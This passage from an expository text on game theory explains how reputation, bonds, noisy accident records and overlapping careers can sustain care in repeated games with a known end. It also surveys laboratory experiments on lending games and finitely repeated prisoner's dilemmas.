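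Managers with overlapping careers can discipline one another without selling anything. Suppose two managers at a time run neighbouring departments, with the chemical firms' original payoffs. Each serves ten periods, and a new manager replaces the older of the two every five. Both take care, except that each manager cuts corners in the last period before retiring, while the younger one still takes care. A full career is then worth 46, with eight periods at 5, one at 0 and one at 6. If anyone departs from this plan, all managers cut corners from then on and earn 1 per period. The younger manager accepts the 0 because refusing would end the arrangement, and the older one takes care until the last period to collect the 6. Benoît and Krishna prove a general theorem of this kind, in which players are treated favourably late in their careers.

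Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, ask how much a very short record can achieve. Each person meets an older partner when young and a younger partner when old. Anyone who exploits a cooperative partner while young carries a stigma, which only the next partner sees. Honest people cooperate with partners who have no stigma. The others, whom the paper calls strategic, always defect when old but may cooperate when young, because a clear record gives them the chance to exploit a trusting partner later.

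Mutual cooperation is worth 1 in this model. If exploiting a cooperative partner is worth 1.5, no strategic young people cooperate when at most a third of the population is honest, and all of them cooperate with unstigmatized partners when at least half is honest. If exploitation is worth 3 and between half and two thirds of the population is honest, there are two stable outcomes. Depending on what people expect, either all strategic young people cooperate with unstigmatized partners or none do. By the paper's formula, if 55 per cent of the population is honest, expectations move towards full cooperation once people expect about 45 per cent of strategic young people to cooperate. If 65 per cent is honest, the threshold is only about 6 per cent. If every stigma is erased before the next meeting, strategic young people have no incentive to cooperate. A manager who can leave a bad safety record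 behind by changing jobs is in much the same position.

Organizations can also dismiss people. In Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei's *Replacement and Reputation* (2025), voters see an officeholder's past performance, which reflects effort imperfectly, and decide whether to keep or replace the officeholder. Some officeholders always work, while opportunists value the job but dislike effort. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei note that the model also fits a board that can fire its chief executive. It could equally describe a company choosing safety managers.

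If effort is a small burden, performance is informative and officeholders are patient, then in one equilibrium everyone always works, but in others opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. Voters in those other equilibria sometimes dismiss an officeholder with a good reputation because they expect a newcomer to work harder. If conditions are too poor to keep opportunists working in every period, every equilibrium eventually settles on an officeholder who always works. Similarly, a company that cannot motivate its safety managers would eventually find one who always works without incentives. This result applies to organizations with no last period, and a firm with a closing date may not last long enough to benefit.

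### Money held back until after the last period

A firm can also give itself something to lose by posting a bond. Suppose it deposits an amount B with a third party, which returns the money after period 20 only if the firm has never cut corners. With client 20, cutting corners saves c and loses B, so the firm takes care if

B ≥ c.

A bond of 0.5 is therefore just enough in the running example, and a slightly larger one makes care strictly better. Client 20 then relies on a firm with a clean record. A firm that lapsed earlier would lose both the bond and all its later clients, so every earlier client can rely on it too. The same bond is enough for a thousand clients, and for clients who demand 99 per cent assurance.

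Whether the firm keeps its bond has to depend on its whole record. If only a lapse in period 20 could forfeit the bond, client 20 would rely on the firm regardless of its earlier conduct. The firm would then have no reason to take care in period 19, and trust would unravel back through the earlier periods. If a lapse in any period forfeits the bond, a firm that lapses in period 19 has no bond left to lose in period 20, so client 20 stays away.

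Deferred pay can do the same for people inside a firm. Benoît and Krishna suggest that pensions, buyouts and even the gold watch that some companies give to retiring employees may work this way. A watch is worth very little compared with a lifetime's wages, but it only has to be worth more than what the employee could gain from a lapse at the end. A manager who could save a great deal of work by skipping a final inspection would need a more valuable reward.

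With a bond, the firm no longer depends on reputation alone. Someone must be able to tell whether the firm took care, and must be obliged to return or keep the money accordingly. If a lapse in the last period is detected only one time in ten, the bond has to be ten times as large as if lapses were always detected. A bond penalizes cutting corners by contract, and the reliance game originally excluded such contracts. But the commitment is only partial, because a bond of 0.5 protects business worth 20 to the firm. The loss of later clients, who are free to rely on the firm or stay away, is the main deterrent to an early lapse.

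Two lasting players can manage with even less outside help. Benoît and Krishna describe an arrangement in which the players pay into a joint account and each proposes a division of the money at the end. The bank pays out only if the proposals match, so it doesn't need to know how the players behaved. Suppose the chemical firms each deposit 2. They both propose equal shares if neither has lapsed, and if one has, they both propose giving all 4 to the other. A firm that lapses in the last period then gains 1 but loses 2. If the firms can vary their care in small steps, Benoît and Krishna's results imply that even a penny to divide is enough in a long game between patient players. The penny supports slightly more care in the last period, which gives the firms a little more to lose in the period before, and so on. The weak point is the punishment, since a firm that has lapsed gets nothing whether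 or not it agrees to the division and could hold out for a share.

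## When outsiders see accidents but not practice

Clean records and forfeitable bonds both depend on someone being able to tell whether the firm took care, and for many hazards nobody outside the firm can. Clients and neighbours see only whether an accident happened, and careful firms sometimes have accidents while careless ones usually don't. Game theorists use "monitoring" to mean what outsiders observe of a player's past actions, and here the monitoring is noisy.

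Suppose a careful firm has accidents in 0.1 per cent of periods and a firm that cuts corners has them in 0.5 per cent. Suppose also, for now, that each firm behaves the same way in every period. A period without an accident multiplies the odds that a firm is careful by 0.999/0.995, or about 1.004, and an accident divides them by five. In the table, the client initially gives the firm a 5 per cent chance of being careful.

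| Periods without an accident | Client's belief that the firm is careful | Chance that a careful firm gets this far | Chance that a careless firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.4% | 98% | 90% |
| 173 | 9.5% | 84% | 42% |
| 734 | 50% | 48% | 2.5% |
| 1,468 | 95% | 23% | 0.06% |

The client's odds that the firm is careful double after 173 clean periods, and the client's belief rises from 5 to 95 per cent after 1,468. A single accident cancels the effect of about 400 clean periods, and more than three quarters of careful firms will have at least one accident within 1,468 periods. Allowing for accidents, a careful firm needs about 2,500 periods on average to raise the client's belief from 5 to 95 per cent.

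A period is one occasion on which something could go wrong. A company that services 1,500 boilers a year can build such a record in a year, while a plant that runs a hazardous process once a year never will. If both accident rates were one-tenth as high, every figure in the first column except the 20 would be about ten times higher. Clients have most reason to demand assurance against severe harms, but these tend to be rare, so accident records provide the least evidence about them.

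### Too few periods to learn from

Slow learning also weakens the firm's reason to take care. Suppose that clients in the reliance game see accidents but not conduct, and that an accident harms the firm only by losing it later business. The clients' payoffs are now averages, so if care is worth 1 per period to a client and prevents one accident in every 250 periods, an accident must reduce the client's payoff by 250.

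Cutting corners saves the firm 0.5 and raises the chance of an accident by 0.4 percentage points. Even if an accident would drive away every later client, those clients must be worth at least 0.5/0.004 = 125 to the firm for care to be worthwhile. (A bond forfeited after an accident would also have to be 125, instead of 0.5.) No client is worth more than 1.5, so an ordinary firm with 83 or fewer clients still to come cuts corners, whatever those clients believe about it.

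In a game with twenty clients, an ordinary firm therefore never takes care. Clients rely on it only if the prior is at least the assurance a they demand. With a prior of 5 per cent and a = 0.5, no client relies on the firm, whereas clients who could see its conduct would be certain to rely on it in the first sixteen periods.

A longer game helps only if it is very long. To win any client in the last 84 periods, the firm needs a reputation of at least a. If it cannot reach a in time, it has no later business to protect, so it cuts corners from the start and clients stay away. With a = 0.5, a client who relies on the firm already expects an accident with a probability of at most 0.3 per cent, so a clean period multiplies the firm's reputation by at most 0.999/0.997. Raising that reputation from 5 to 50 per cent then takes at least 1,149 clean periods. No client will rely on the firm unless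 at least 1,233 periods remain, compared with five when clients see everything. For clients who demand 99 per cent assurance, the minimum is about 75,000 periods, compared with 299 when clients see everything.

### What patience can still secure

In theory, Levine and Fudenberg's lower bound on a patient firm's payoff still holds when outsiders see only outcomes, as long as different conduct produces different frequencies of outcomes. They extended the bound to this case in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992).

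Mailath and Samuelson present a short proof by Gossner that uses a measure of how badly clients predict what they see. If outcomes have true probabilities P and clients expect probabilities Q, the expected error in one period is the sum of P ln(P/Q) over the possible outcomes. Suppose clients initially believe there is a 5 per cent chance that the firm is a type that always takes care. Whatever else they believe, they must then give any record at least 5 per cent of the probability it would have if the firm were this type. So if a firm always takes care, its clients' expected errors over all periods total at most ln(1/0.05), or about 3.

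When customers see effort directly, each refusal uses up at least 0.69 of this total, which limits refusals in the customized-product game to four. When they see only accidents, a customer who puts the chance of high effort at one half expects an accident rate of 0.3 per cent instead of the true 0.1 per cent. The expected error is then only 0.0009, so the same total allows about 3,300 refusals on average.

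When effort is visible, a discount factor of 0.99 guarantees the firm an average of 1.92. When outsiders see only accidents, the firm would need a discount factor of about 0.99999 to guarantee the same average. If a period is a day, that means discounting the future by less than half a per cent a year. Few firms are that patient, but a firm that does hundreds of jobs a day would not need to be, because its periods would be much shorter.

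The theorem concerns a game with no last period, but the limit on total errors holds for any number of periods. It therefore also applies to a game with a known end, provided outsiders see the results of the firm's conduct even when they refuse to deal with it. About 3,300 refusals would be a small part of a game of 100,000 periods, but they could take up all of a game of 1,000. The firm must also survive long enough for customers to learn, and a serious accident can put it out of business. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that if the players' actions can end the game for good, reputation may no longer restrict what the long-lived player earns.

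### Why a reputation wears away

Noise makes a reputation slower to build and harder to keep. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (working paper 2002, journal version 2004), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson consider a firm that is either ordinary or committed to some plan. Every outcome is possible whatever the firm does, but enough observations would reveal its conduct. If an ordinary firm would not follow the plan once clients knew its type, its clients almost surely learn eventually that it is ordinary.

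Evidence changes clients' beliefs less as they become more certain. An accident lowers a reputation of 99.9 per cent only to 99.5 per cent, even if clients assume that ordinary firms always cut corners, and clients who demand 99 per cent assurance still rely on the firm. A lapse only raises the chance of an accident, so it does the firm almost no harm, and an ordinary firm will occasionally lapse. But those lapses make its accidents slightly more frequent than a committed firm's, and clients can detect the difference in a long enough record.

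Cripps and colleagues show that an ordinary firm could not avoid this by always taking care if play depends only on its reputation. Clients who were certain that both types took care would learn nothing from an accident. An accident would then have no consequences, so the firm would have no reason to take care. Exact monitoring avoids this problem because a single lapse would prove that the firm is ordinary.

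This loss of reputation is compatible with the lower bound on payoffs, because the bound applies to the discounted average payoff from the start of the game, in which distant periods count for little. Mailath and Samuelson describe a product-choice game in which good results follow high effort two thirds of the time and low effort one third of the time. If customers know the firm is ordinary, it exerts low effort in every period and earns 1. If they instead assign a small prior probability to a type that always exerts high effort, a patient enough ordinary firm averages at least 1.75 in every equilibrium. Yet in some of these equilibria the firm almost certainly ends up exerting low effort forever. Clients who rely on it thousands of periods from now will bear the resulting accidents, even though a patient firm may care little about periods that distant.

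The result describes the limit of a game with no last period, and when accidents are rare, play takes a long time to approach that limit. If an ordinary firm cuts corners in one period out of ten, and this raises its accident rate from 0.1 to 0.14 per cent, clients who start out 95 per cent sure that it is committed would need about 83,000 periods, on average, to become 95 per cent sure that it is not. In a short game with a known end, the firm will have stopped taking care long before that because it has too few future clients left. But it is still tempted to lapse earlier in the game, when its reputation is good enough that one more accident would do it almost no harm.

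Cripps and colleagues mention a related result for finitely repeated games. Jackson and Kalai study such a game when new players play it again and again without a new draw of types. Eventually, reputation can no longer affect play in any round, even though the players see each other's actions exactly.

A firm's reputation can last if its type can change. Wolitzky reports a result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson for a firm whose type has a small, constant chance of being redrawn each period, as might happen when new managers arrive. After any history, the firm can expect at least what it could expect at the start of a game with a lower prior, equal to the original prior times the chance of a redraw. With an original prior of 5 per cent and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a redraw each period, the lower prior is 1 in 20,000. The limit on clients' total error rises only from about 3 to about 10,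 so the guarantee weakens much less than the prior does.

Firms with good reputations also have more to lose, and in some models this keeps them careful. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) treats reputation as the market's belief about a firm's current quality, which depends on its past investments. When customers learn through bad news, the incentive to invest rises with reputation. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which a breakdown proves that quality is low. Firms above some level of reputation invest and never break down, while a firm that has broken down stops investing for good. The accidents in the worked example are far from proof, so they give firms a much weaker incentive to be careful.

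### Clients with short memories

Forgetting can also sustain a reputation, because old evidence never accumulates enough to make new evidence irrelevant. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, considers clients who see only how many times the firm took care in its last K periods. They do not see the order of events or know how long the firm has been in business. Their payoffs are the same as in the reliance game, but the clients and the firm move at the same time, and care costs the firm less when clients trust it.

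A patient firm then earns at least its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if clients remember only one period. Because care costs a trusted firm less, a firm never gains by spoiling a good record and rebuilding it later. An ordinary firm therefore spoils a clean record at most once, so clients who see a clean record can be nearly certain that the firm will take care again.

Longer memories can leave clients worse off. Suppose an ordinary firm cuts corners once every K periods. A client who sees one lapse in the last K periods knows that the firm is ordinary, but also knows that the chance of a lapse today is only about 1/K. If 1/K is less than 1 − a, the risk the client tolerates, the client relies on the firm anyway, and the firm has no reason to stop. This pattern is possible once memory reaches three periods when a = 0.6, and just over 100 when a = 0.99. Pei proves that clients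 get close to their best possible payoff in every equilibrium only if their memory is shorter than some cut-off.

Pei's guarantee would weaken if firms saved more by cutting corners when clients trusted them, perhaps because those clients supervise them less. Liu and Skrzypacz study that case with clients who see the exact order of recent events. Wolitzky explains that these clients trust a firm more the longer it has gone without a betrayal, and that an ordinary firm exploits them whenever its visible record is clean, which starts the cycle again.

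Pei's results tolerate a small amount of noise, but they do not cover accident records as noisy as those in the example. A client who remembered only the last twenty periods would rarely see a difference between a careful firm and a careless one. The results also do not cover games with a known last period, because the clients in his model cannot tell how many periods have passed.

### When the product may be unsafe too

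So far, only the firm's conduct has affected the accident rate. Now suppose some products are more dangerous than others, so that a hazardous one causes accidents in 0.5 per cent of periods if the firm takes care and in 2.5 per cent if it cuts corners. Clients who observe a rate of 0.5 per cent can't tell a careful firm with a hazardous product from a careless firm with a safe one, however many periods of accident data they have.

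Even customers who see a firm's conduct exactly may draw the wrong conclusion about its product. In *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions*, an ethical firm gives good service unless a worker is ill. Customers don't see the illness, so the firm appears to choose its service at random. In one example, the committed firm usually makes a high effort and occasionally an intermediate one, and its product is worth buying. Customers would rather choose one of two mediocre alternatives than buy from either of two other kinds of firm, one of which starts with high effort and the other with intermediate effort.

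Any effort level that a firm with the good product chooses at the start can now hurt its reputation. High effort makes customers suspect it is the first kind of firm, intermediate effort makes them suspect it is the second, and low effort shows that it is not the committed firm. In this equilibrium, the firm earns one half, however patient it is. If the committed firm always made a high effort, the firm with the good product could guarantee itself about 1, because copying the committed firm would never count against it.

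The problem does not arise in every market. Wolitzky reports Pei's finding that a patient firm can still secure its commitment payoff when clients have only two choices and high effort is a sign of a good product. A firm with a safe design may well find care more worthwhile than a firm whose product will fail anyway. If so, clients who see evidence of care can be more confident in the product too.

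### The honest mechanic nobody hires

In all these models, the firm wants a reputation for doing what clients want. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct a case in which an honest expert acts against the client in order to look honest.

A mechanic serves one motorist after another, with no last period. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives the motorist a payoff of 1, and the wrong one gives a payoff of −2. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, while a bad one replaces every engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic did, but not which ones the cars needed.

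Suppose motorists start out believing there is a 1 per cent chance that the mechanic is bad. If honest mechanics always did the right repair, each engine replacement would double the odds that the mechanic is bad. Motorists would keep hiring the mechanic until the probability of a bad mechanic passed two thirds, which would happen at the eighth replacement in a row.

An honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and now sees another car that needs a new engine. Replacing it earns the mechanic 1 now and nothing afterwards, because no one will hire a mechanic who has replaced eight in a row. An unnecessary tune-up loses the mechanic 2 now but proves honesty, since a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. With a discount factor above three quarters, the mechanic prefers the tune-up. The eighth motorist foresees this and stays away, because a mechanic who always does a tune-up is wrong half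 the time, which would lose the motorist 0.5 on average. But then no one will hire the mechanic after seven engines in a row, so the same reasoning applies to the seventh motorist, and so on back to the first. As a result, nobody ever hires the mechanic, even one who is 99 per cent likely to be honest.

This complete collapse depends on the assumption that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved honest. Without it, motorists may sometimes hire, but an honest mechanic's average payoff still falls to zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

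A known end destroys trust in the reliance game, but it helps here. The unnecessary tune-up leaves the mechanic 3 worse off today than the right repair, and each later motorist is worth at most 1 to him. An honest mechanic therefore does the right repair when fewer than three motorists are still to come. If there are only ten motorists in all, honest repairs throughout are an equilibrium, because by the time a mechanic could have replaced seven engines, too little business remains to justify an unnecessary tune-up.

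Several other changes would rescue the market. Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid the losses if they all have long-run objectives. The owner of a fleet, for instance, might accept some risk to find out whether a mechanic is honest. Adding a type of mechanic committed to the right repair can also help. With these payoffs, Wolitzky's formula guarantees that motorists hire if this type has a probability above one third, but a small probability does little unless a bad mechanic is far less likely than the committed type.

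Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, asks whether forgetting would help. The damage persists if motorists see a long but limited stretch of history that includes who hired the mechanic. Those who no longer see the suspicious repairs still see that earlier motorists stayed away, so they stay away too. Word of mouth that fades works better. If each motorist's experience reaches at most half a future customer on average, an honest mechanic does the right repair, and some motorists hear enough to avoid a bad mechanic.

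### When looking safe makes clients less safe

In *When is reputation bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) argue that the problem arises because clients are free to stay away and everything the expert could do to attract them might also be a sign of a bad type. Incident reports can create similar conditions. Suppose a firm should tell clients about every dangerous fault it finds, and careless firms have more faults to report. A careful firm that has already reported several may then keep quiet about the next one to avoid seeming careless. If clients expect this, they can no longer count on the warnings that made the firm worth relying on.

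The parallel is imperfect, because a tune-up proves that the mechanic is honest, but careless firms can keep quiet about faults as easily as careful ones. A careful firm therefore gains less by hiding a fault than the mechanic gains from a false repair. If careless firms seldom look for faults, clients may even take a report as a sign of care, and a firm that wants to look safe will then report more. Whether reputation discourages reporting depends on which firms clients expect to report most.

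Customers can put strong pressure on experts to give favourable reports. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* finds that customers of California's vehicle emission inspectors were 30 per cent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Demand also responded to a firm's failure rate across all its customers. These motorists wanted a pass, however, and a client whose own safety is at stake has more reason to value bad news.

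Hiding incidents can also destroy the value of a clean record for firms that hide nothing. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a firm that can erase its bad records and an honest type that never does. If firms are likely to last a long time, clients expect an honest one to have a long record, so they distrust a firm whose record is short. The firm can build a reputation and will eventually do well, but so slowly that its lifetime payoff is close to zero in every equilibrium. This holds even if the firm is very patient and clients are almost certain from the start that it is honest.

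## How people and language models play games with a known end

Experimenters can set most of what the theory takes as given. They can announce the last round, choose the payoffs and decide how many players are committed types. They have much less control over what players believe about each other, which makes many of the results hard to interpret. Here a "round" is one play of the stage game, and a "game" is the full series of rounds with one partner. In most of these experiments, people play many games, each with a new partner, so that they can learn how the game works.

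### Lending to a borrower who may be honest

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used an eight-round lending game with the same order of moves as the reliance game. A lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower who gets the loan then repays it or reneges. Most borrowers earned more by reneging, but the experimenters set the payoffs so that a small, fixed share earned more by repaying. These borrowers served as the committed type.

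In the sequential equilibrium, a borrower who prefers to renege repays in the early rounds and reneges increasingly often towards the end. After many repetitions, people played roughly this way, except that borrowers kept repaying until later in the game and repaid more often than in the equilibrium. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by assuming that lenders saw an additional 17 per cent chance that a borrower would prefer to repay. They called this a "homemade" prior because the players brought it to the experiment themselves.

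A homemade prior of that size would matter a great deal in the reliance game. Suppose there are eight periods, clients demand 80 per cent assurance and the experimenter commits 5 per cent of firms to safe practice. A firm needs a prior above 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, to win its first client, so at 5 per cent nobody relies on it. If clients add 17 percentage points of their own, the prior rises to 22 per cent and the first client relies on the firm.

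Camerer and Weigelt also ran sessions in which no borrower had payoffs that favoured repaying, and compared the results with what a 17 per cent prior alone would imply. *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) reports that the match was surprisingly good. The comparison matters because one could rescue almost any theory by choosing a belief to fit the behaviour. The result is still some of the best evidence that people act on beliefs about hidden types.

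Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, repeated the experiment and got similar results with the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, people's behaviour changed systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts, and no homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt used could explain the change. The prior Ochs and Neral estimated from their own data was also inconsistent with the earlier 17 per cent.

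The reliance game shows why this test was hard to pass. If the firm's saving from cutting corners rises from 0.5 to 1, an undecided client in the end phase has to rely more often, with probability one half instead of one third, while the firm takes care as often as before. Most people would expect clients to be warier of a firm that has more to gain by cheating. The result of Ochs and Neral is therefore stronger evidence against the theory's account of the end phase than against the simpler idea that borrowers repay early to look honest.

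Cox and colleagues report that homemade priors also failed to explain the departures from sequential equilibrium that Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) found in a chain-store game.

### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Andreoni and Miller (1993) had people play a series of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector got 12 and the other player got nothing. People cooperated more than in one-shot games, and more in early rounds than in late ones. Between the first game and the last, cooperation rose from 36 to 86 per cent in round one and fell from 14 per cent to zero in round ten.

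On average, these players behave much like those in Kreps and colleagues' model. But average cooperation would also decline over the ten rounds if some players always defected, some cooperated to the end and others stopped cooperating at various points in between, even if nobody was trying to build a reputation.

Cooper and co-authors (1996) therefore looked at individuals in a similar ten-round experiment and found that only 25 per cent played as reputation building requires. In the final round of the last game, 27 per cent of choices were still cooperative. A player who cares only about their own payoff has no reason to cooperate then, so at least some of these people probably cared about their partner's payoff or about returning a favour. Exploiting a partner also paid relatively little in this experiment, so they would have given up little money by cooperating.

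### When partners can see the record

Cox and colleagues tried to remove the uncertainty that reputation depends on. They had 264 Ohio State University students play ten-round games with Andreoni and Miller's payoffs, but with one player moving first in each round. The second player said in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. If we treat mutual defection as a client staying away, this is the reliance game with a = 4/7 and c = 5/3.

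Each student played five games, and then five more against new partners. In half of the sessions, both players could see all the choices the other had made in the first five games. In the rest, only the second mover could see the first mover's choices. Students did not know during the first five games that anyone would see their choices later, so they had no reason to try to build a good reputation with future partners.

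Cooperation rose when first movers could see whether a second mover had ever defected against a cooperating partner. Trust should have unravelled from the start, because a second mover who has done so, even in round ten, cannot be committed to tit-for-tat.

| | First five games | Second five games |
|---|---|---|
| First movers, second mover's record hidden | 43% | 53% |
| First movers, second mover's record visible | 43% | 61% |
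| Second movers, own record hidden | 56% | 68% |
| Second movers, own record visible | 57% | 73% |

*Second movers' figures show how often they chose to answer cooperation with cooperation.*

The gap between hidden and visible records in the second five games is only weakly significant, with p-values of 0.13 and 0.14 on a two-sided test. It is safer to conclude that showing the records did not reduce cooperation than that it increased it. Even the weaker conclusion is a problem for the theory. In the sessions with visible records, 38 second movers had mostly played in ways that marked them as uncommitted. Under the theory, all of them should then have defected from the start, but only 10 did, and 21 became mainly cooperative.

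These results are strong evidence against a model in which the only reputation worth having is for playing tit-for-tat to the very end. They fit better with a looser idea of reputation. If a partner has cooperated through round eight in game after game, it makes sense to cooperate through round seven, even though the partner is plainly not committed. Cox and colleagues propose a similar idea, in which each player roughly guesses when the other will stop cooperating, without considering whether a rational opponent would stop then. A player who thinks every stopping round is equally likely will cooperate until the next-to-last round.

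### Why longer games start better

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results about what people learn from playing the game repeatedly. Selten and Stoecker (1986) found that cooperation broke down earlier as people gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found that it lasted longer. To explain the conflict, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyzed the raw data from five experiments, with 340 participants in all, and then added a new experiment.

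In the older data, experience lowered average cooperation in games of two or four rounds and raised it in games of ten. A common explanation is that people can reason backward through a few rounds but not many. Embrey and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a longer game offers more rounds of mutual cooperation without increasing the risk of trying it, because a player who stops cooperating after the first betrayal can be betrayed only once.

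To measure this balance, they rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round and mutual defection 0. A lone defector then gets 1 + g, and the partner gets −ℓ. They compare just two plans for a game of H rounds: always defecting, and cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for good. Suppose there is a probability p that the partner follows the cooperative plan and otherwise always defects. The cooperative plan earns pH − (1 − p)ℓ on average, and always defecting earns p(1 + g). The two are equal when

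p = ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g).

This measure is the lowest chance of having a cooperative partner that makes cooperation worth trying. For the two chemical firms, g and ℓ are both 0.25, so in a ten-round game a chance of just under 3 per cent is enough. The measure is rough because it ignores the better plan of cooperating until just before the end.

The new experiment varied this balance and the number of rounds separately. Students at New York University played 20 or 30 games each, of either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always paid each player 51, and mutual defection 39. In the "difficult" version, a lone defector got 87 and the partner got 5. In the "easy" version, these payoffs were 63 and 22. Embrey and colleagues chose the numbers so that the difficult game with eight rounds and the easy game with four require the same minimum chance of a cooperative partner for cooperation to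 be worthwhile, about 41 per cent.

| Version | Chance of a cooperative partner required | Cooperation in round one, games 1–15 and 16–30 | Cooperation in the last round, games 1–15 and 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29%, 20% | 4%, 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49%, 57% | 8%, 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49%, 45% | 10%, 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80%, 88% | 9%, 3% |

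First-round cooperation was statistically indistinguishable between the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round one. If the extra steps of backward reasoning mattered in themselves, people should have cooperated more at the start of the eight-round game. They seem instead to have weighed what they could gain from a cooperative partner against the chance that their partner would not cooperate.

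That kind of weighing is also central to the reputation models. But the experiment doesn't show what kind of cooperative partner people were hoping for. It might have been a committed type, someone who values fairness, or someone who hadn't thought about the last round.

### How the end of cooperation creeps forward

With practice, people in all of these experiments moved towards what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of seven cooperates in the first six rounds and defects from round seven on. If either player defects earlier, the player defects in every later round. In Andreoni and Miller's data, the share of play consistent with a threshold strategy rose from 29 per cent in the first game to 79 per cent in the last. In the new experiment, it rose from 60 to 85 per cent.

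Two opposing effects of experience explain how the earlier studies could disagree. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, so cooperation breaks down early in many games for no strategic reason. As players settle on threshold strategies, these early breakdowns become rarer and average cooperation rises. But once a player expects the partner to stop cooperating in round seven, the best response is to stop in round six, which lowers cooperation. In short games, this second effect soon outweighs the first. In long games, an experiment may end while average cooperation is still rising.

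Embrey and colleagues saw both effects in the easy eight-round game. First-round cooperation rose to almost 90 per cent. But among pairs who both cooperated in round one, the first defection came earlier as the session went on. The most common round for cooperation to break down, excluding round one, moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

People were therefore working through the backward induction very slowly, by experience. To see where this would lead, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated many more games. In three of the four versions, simulated cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent for a very long time, though by the thousandth game cooperation had dropped to 20 per cent in round four and 9 per cent in round five. The simulations extrapolate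 far beyond the actual sessions, which had at most 30 games, and the researchers cannot rule out that cooperation would eventually settle above zero.

The payoffs explain most of the difference in speed. When Embrey and colleagues gave the difficult payoffs to the simulated participants from the easy eight-round game, cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 games. In the easy version, people who stopped cooperating a round or two too late lowered their payoff very little, so they had little reason to change. This fits Radner's idea that players settle for nearly the best payoff.

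The unraveling of cooperation fits the reputation models of 1982 less well. In those models, the length of the end phase depends on the prior, which stays the same each time the game starts with a new partner, but in the laboratory, beliefs about partners clearly changed from one game to the next. Embrey and colleagues also found no one who cooperated whatever the partner did, and even the most cooperative participant defected at least 34 times. Taking the most cooperative people out of the simulations made cooperation unravel faster, as a reputation model would predict, but the effect was limited. Reputation may help slow the unraveling, but a model of players who learn from experience can produce the main pattern without it.

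### Strategy, fairness and confusion

It is hard to tell from choices alone whether someone cooperates to protect a reputation, to be fair or by mistake. In an experiment that Cox and colleagues describe, Reuben and Suetens (2012) separated the first two motives by letting players give one answer for the last round and another for all earlier rounds. Players who returned cooperation except in the last round were protecting their reputation, unlike those who returned it in the last round too. Between a third and two thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so for their reputation, so neither motive alone would explain the results.

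But people can want to keep a partner's trust without pretending to be a committed type. Kagel and McGee (2016) had teams of two play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and recorded the messages between teammates. Teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and planned to defect one round earlier, without considering that the opponents might be thinking the same way. Cox and colleagues report that the messages contained no sign of teams considering what their opponents believed about them or trying to pass for an irrational player. The ordinary player in Kreps and colleagues' model has to do both. People might act on such reasoning without putting it into words, but the messages describe threshold strategies almost exactly.

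Confusion may also account for some of the cooperation. Burton-Chellew and co-authors (2016) compared how people play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared fund, with other people and with computers. According to Embrey and colleagues, the comparison suggests that much apparent concern for others is misunderstanding of how to earn the most money. That experiment used a different game, but similar confusion could affect the first few games in any of these studies, before people settle into threshold strategies.

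### Random endings and faster replies

If people cooperate because they have future payoffs to protect, they should cooperate more when no round is certain to be the last. Dal Bó (2005) compared games of a known length with games that had the same expected length but continued after each round with a fixed probability. With four rounds expected, people cooperated 38 per cent of the time when the ending was random and 21 per cent when it was fixed. With two rounds expected, the figures were 27 and 10 per cent. Cooperation due only to fairness or confusion should not depend on how the game ends, so this gap suggests that people take future payoffs into account.

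Other experiments have found smaller differences. Normann and Wallace (2012) compared known, random and ambiguous lengths and found no significant effect on cooperation. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012) found that cooperation broke down closer to the end when people were uncertain about the number of rounds than when they knew it. Many participants also kept cooperating after learning privately how many rounds remained, as Salmi's model of private end dates would predict.

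In *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), Friedman and Oprea concluded that the backward induction argument loses its force when players can react quickly. A player who can respond almost at once to a defection loses little by waiting for the other to defect first, but a player who defects too early gives up all the cooperation that would have followed.

We can use Embrey and colleagues' formula to estimate how large this effect could be. With the easy payoffs, cooperation in a four-round game is worth trying only if the chance of a cooperative partner is at least 41 per cent. Splitting the same time into 80 shorter rounds, so that each player can respond twenty times as often, lowers the required chance to below 2 per cent. A player then only has to think it slightly possible that the other will cooperate for a while, even if no one is a committed type.

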